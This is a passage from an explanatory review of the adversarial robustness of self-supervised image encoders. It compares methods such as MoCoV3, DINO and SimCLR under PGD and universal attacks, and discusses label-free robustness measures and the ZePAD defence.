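Those perturbations are a poor basis for comparing architectures. The researchers had to adapt several attacks designed for convolutional networks, and some adaptations appear to have failed. One attack reduced all four transformers to exactly 0.10% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but left the two ResNets at about 68%. Three versions of another attack lowered the transformers' accuracy by less than one percentage point but reduced that of DINO's ResNet to as little as 16.2%.

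The researchers also tested masked autoencoders and DINOv2. Çağatan and colleagues report that neither was consistently more or less robust than the other encoders.

### Batch size, training length and augmentation

Batch size had little effect on BYOL, the only method available with more than one batch size. Its drop over all attacks was 49% with batches of 128 and 50% with batches of 512. Longer training helped slightly. SwAV's drop fell from 60% after 100 epochs to 57% after 800. Its accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget rose from 18.9% to 26.5%, still far below MoCoV3's 37.9% after only 100 epochs.

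Augmentation may affect robustness more than is apparent from the average drop, which was 55% for BYOL trained without colour distortion and 48% for the standard version. Under PGD at the smaller budget, the encoder trained without colour distortion retained 40% of its clean accuracy and the standard one retained 53%. The gap is smaller in the average largely because the average includes weak attacks. The result fits the idea that learning to ignore random changes gives an encoder some protection against adversarial ones, but each version was trained only once.

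### Why public checkpoints cannot isolate a cause

Researchers usually publish checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights) from their best training recipe, and these recipes differ in many ways at once. MoCoV3 trained for 1,000 epochs and SwAV for 800, far longer than supervised networks usually train. The methods also differ in their losses, heads, augmentations and batch sizes. DINO and SwAV, both weak under PGD, train on extra small crops that the others don't use.

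The supervised network therefore differs from MoCoV3 in much more than its use of labels. If strong augmentation makes features more robust, a supervised network with the same augmentation might be just as robust. Çağatan and colleagues say they lack fully controlled baselines because no suitable public checkpoints exist.

A controlled test would train a supervised encoder with the same augmentation, batch size, number of epochs and projection head as one of the label-free methods, then change one part at a time. It would also repeat each run from several random starting points, because the paper has only one network per method and so doesn't show how much results vary between runs of the same method.

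### Are contrastive encoders more fragile?

Gupta and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that contrastive encoders were more vulnerable than supervised ones, and they gave two related reasons.

They first point to how the features spread out. The contrastive loss pushes every photograph away from every other, so the features spread almost evenly over a sphere. Supervised training gathers each class into a cluster and can leave gaps between clusters. Without such gaps, images of other classes are likely to lie closer, so a smaller shift in the features can change the prediction.

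False negative pairs make this worse. Contrastive training without labels pushes two photographs of different dogs apart, although a classifier should put them together. If all classes are equally common, about one in ten of the other images in a CIFAR-10 batch belongs to the same class as a given image, compared with about one in a thousand on ImageNet. If false negatives are an important cause, the problem should be worse for contrastive encoders on datasets with few classes.

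Çağatan and colleagues say their findings contradict this work, because the contrastive MoCoV3 was the most robust ResNet in their comparison and the non-contrastive DINO was the weakest against per-image attacks. But their detailed results partly agree with it. Under PGD at the smaller budget on ImageNet, SimCLR, MoCoV1 and MoCoV2 were all less accurate than the supervised network, and MoCoV3 was the only contrastive model that was not.

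These results weaken the explanation more than the observation. MoCoV3 was more robust than the supervised network, even though it uses the same kind of loss as SimCLR and has the same false negatives. DINO and SwAV were about as fragile as SimCLR, but they do not push individual photographs apart. Uniformly spread features may still contribute to fragility, but something else must account for these differences.

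The researchers also measured distances within and between classes for the CIFAR-10 features and found no meaningful relation to robustness. This does not rule out the argument about gaps, because their measure does not account for how far an attack moves the features.

### A measure that needs no labels

All these results depend on a classifier, and different classifiers can rank the same encoders differently. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) therefore proposed measures that use only the encoder and a set of images.

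One of them is the breakaway risk. For an image $x$, let $\hat x$ be the perturbed version within the budget whose features lie furthest from those of $x$. With $d$ for distance in feature space and $x'$ for another image drawn at random, the risk is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[\,d(f(\hat x), f(x')) < d(f(\hat x), f(x))\,\big]$$

This is the probability that an attacked image is closer to an unrelated image than to its original. With ordinary distances, the measure avoids the scale problem of the Jacobian norm. It also adjusts to how densely the features are packed, because a small movement matters more where other images are close.

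To estimate the risk, Petrov and Kwiatkowska run PGD with $d(f(\hat x), f(x))$ in place of the classification loss. The attack must start from a slightly perturbed image, because the distance is zero at the original image and gives no useful gradient. A weak attack underestimates the risk, just as it overestimates robust accuracy.

An encoder can fail seriously even when its breakaway risk is small. If the risk for one image is 0.1% and the dataset contains 50,000 images, about 50 of them lie closer to the attacked image than its original does. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report how often the original is the nearest image to the attacked one.

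Breakaway risk is a stricter measure than classification accuracy because it rises when an attack moves one dog's features next to another dog's, even if the predicted class stays the same. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this strictness by arguing that a perturbed image that looks identical to its original should always be closer to that original than to any other image, whatever the features are later used for.

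They compared leading encoders on several measures of this kind, and none was best on all of them. Adversarial training with their label-free attacks improved most of the measures. For MoCoV2, it tripled certified accuracy with a linear probe. It also halved the success rate of impersonation attacks, in which an attacker alters a picture of, say, a cat so that its features nearly match those of a picture of a dog.

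### Attacks on tasks the attacker has never seen

Impersonation is a practical risk because many applications build on the same public encoders. An attacker can download the encoder and prepare a perturbation without access to the private classifier. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes two methods, PAP and AdvEncoder, that need neither the encoder's training data nor the data for the later task. Their perturbations can still work after the user fine-tunes the encoder.

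PAP mainly targets the lowest layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and change relatively little during fine-tuning. Çağatan and colleagues used its basic version, L4A-base, as one of their universal attacks. On ImageNet, it left DINO with 51.1% accuracy, the supervised network with 26.7% and SimCLR with 7.8%. DINO had the lowest accuracy of the eight ResNets under PGD at the smaller budget but the highest under L4A-base, so robustness to one attack does not predict robustness to the other.

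Full fine-tuning can stop such an attack, as it did for the masked autoencoder that Pulfer and colleagues tested. Training only small additions to the network gives much less protection.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the more direct defence, but it reduces clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues report that one such method, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. They add that users must repeat the procedure for every new task.

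The paper's own defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders to try to avoid both drawbacks. Two are public encoders trained with different label-free methods, and the defender fine-tunes them adversarially once. The defender trains the third on clean local data. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system combines the classifiers' predictions according to each one's confidence. The third encoder's classifier is meant to be the most confident on clean images, and the other two on perturbed ones.

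Lei and colleagues call the result "zero-sacrifice", and their averages nearly support this. They tested the defence on 11 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 82.6% to 82.5% on STL-10. Some encoders lost accuracy, by up to 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, and six of the 11 did worse on STL-10.

On SVHN, the ZePAD defence raised average clean accuracy from 66.4% to 94.6%, but a large part of that gain probably comes from its third encoder, which is trained on the local images. The undefended system relies on a single encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the local encoder by itself would be a fairer baseline.

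The paper reports gains in robust accuracy of more than 70 points in some cases, against an attacker who uses public encoders and does not have the local one. A more determined attacker could train a substitute for the local encoder, as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet's hidden autoencoders. The attack could also raise the confidence of whichever classifier makes a mistake.
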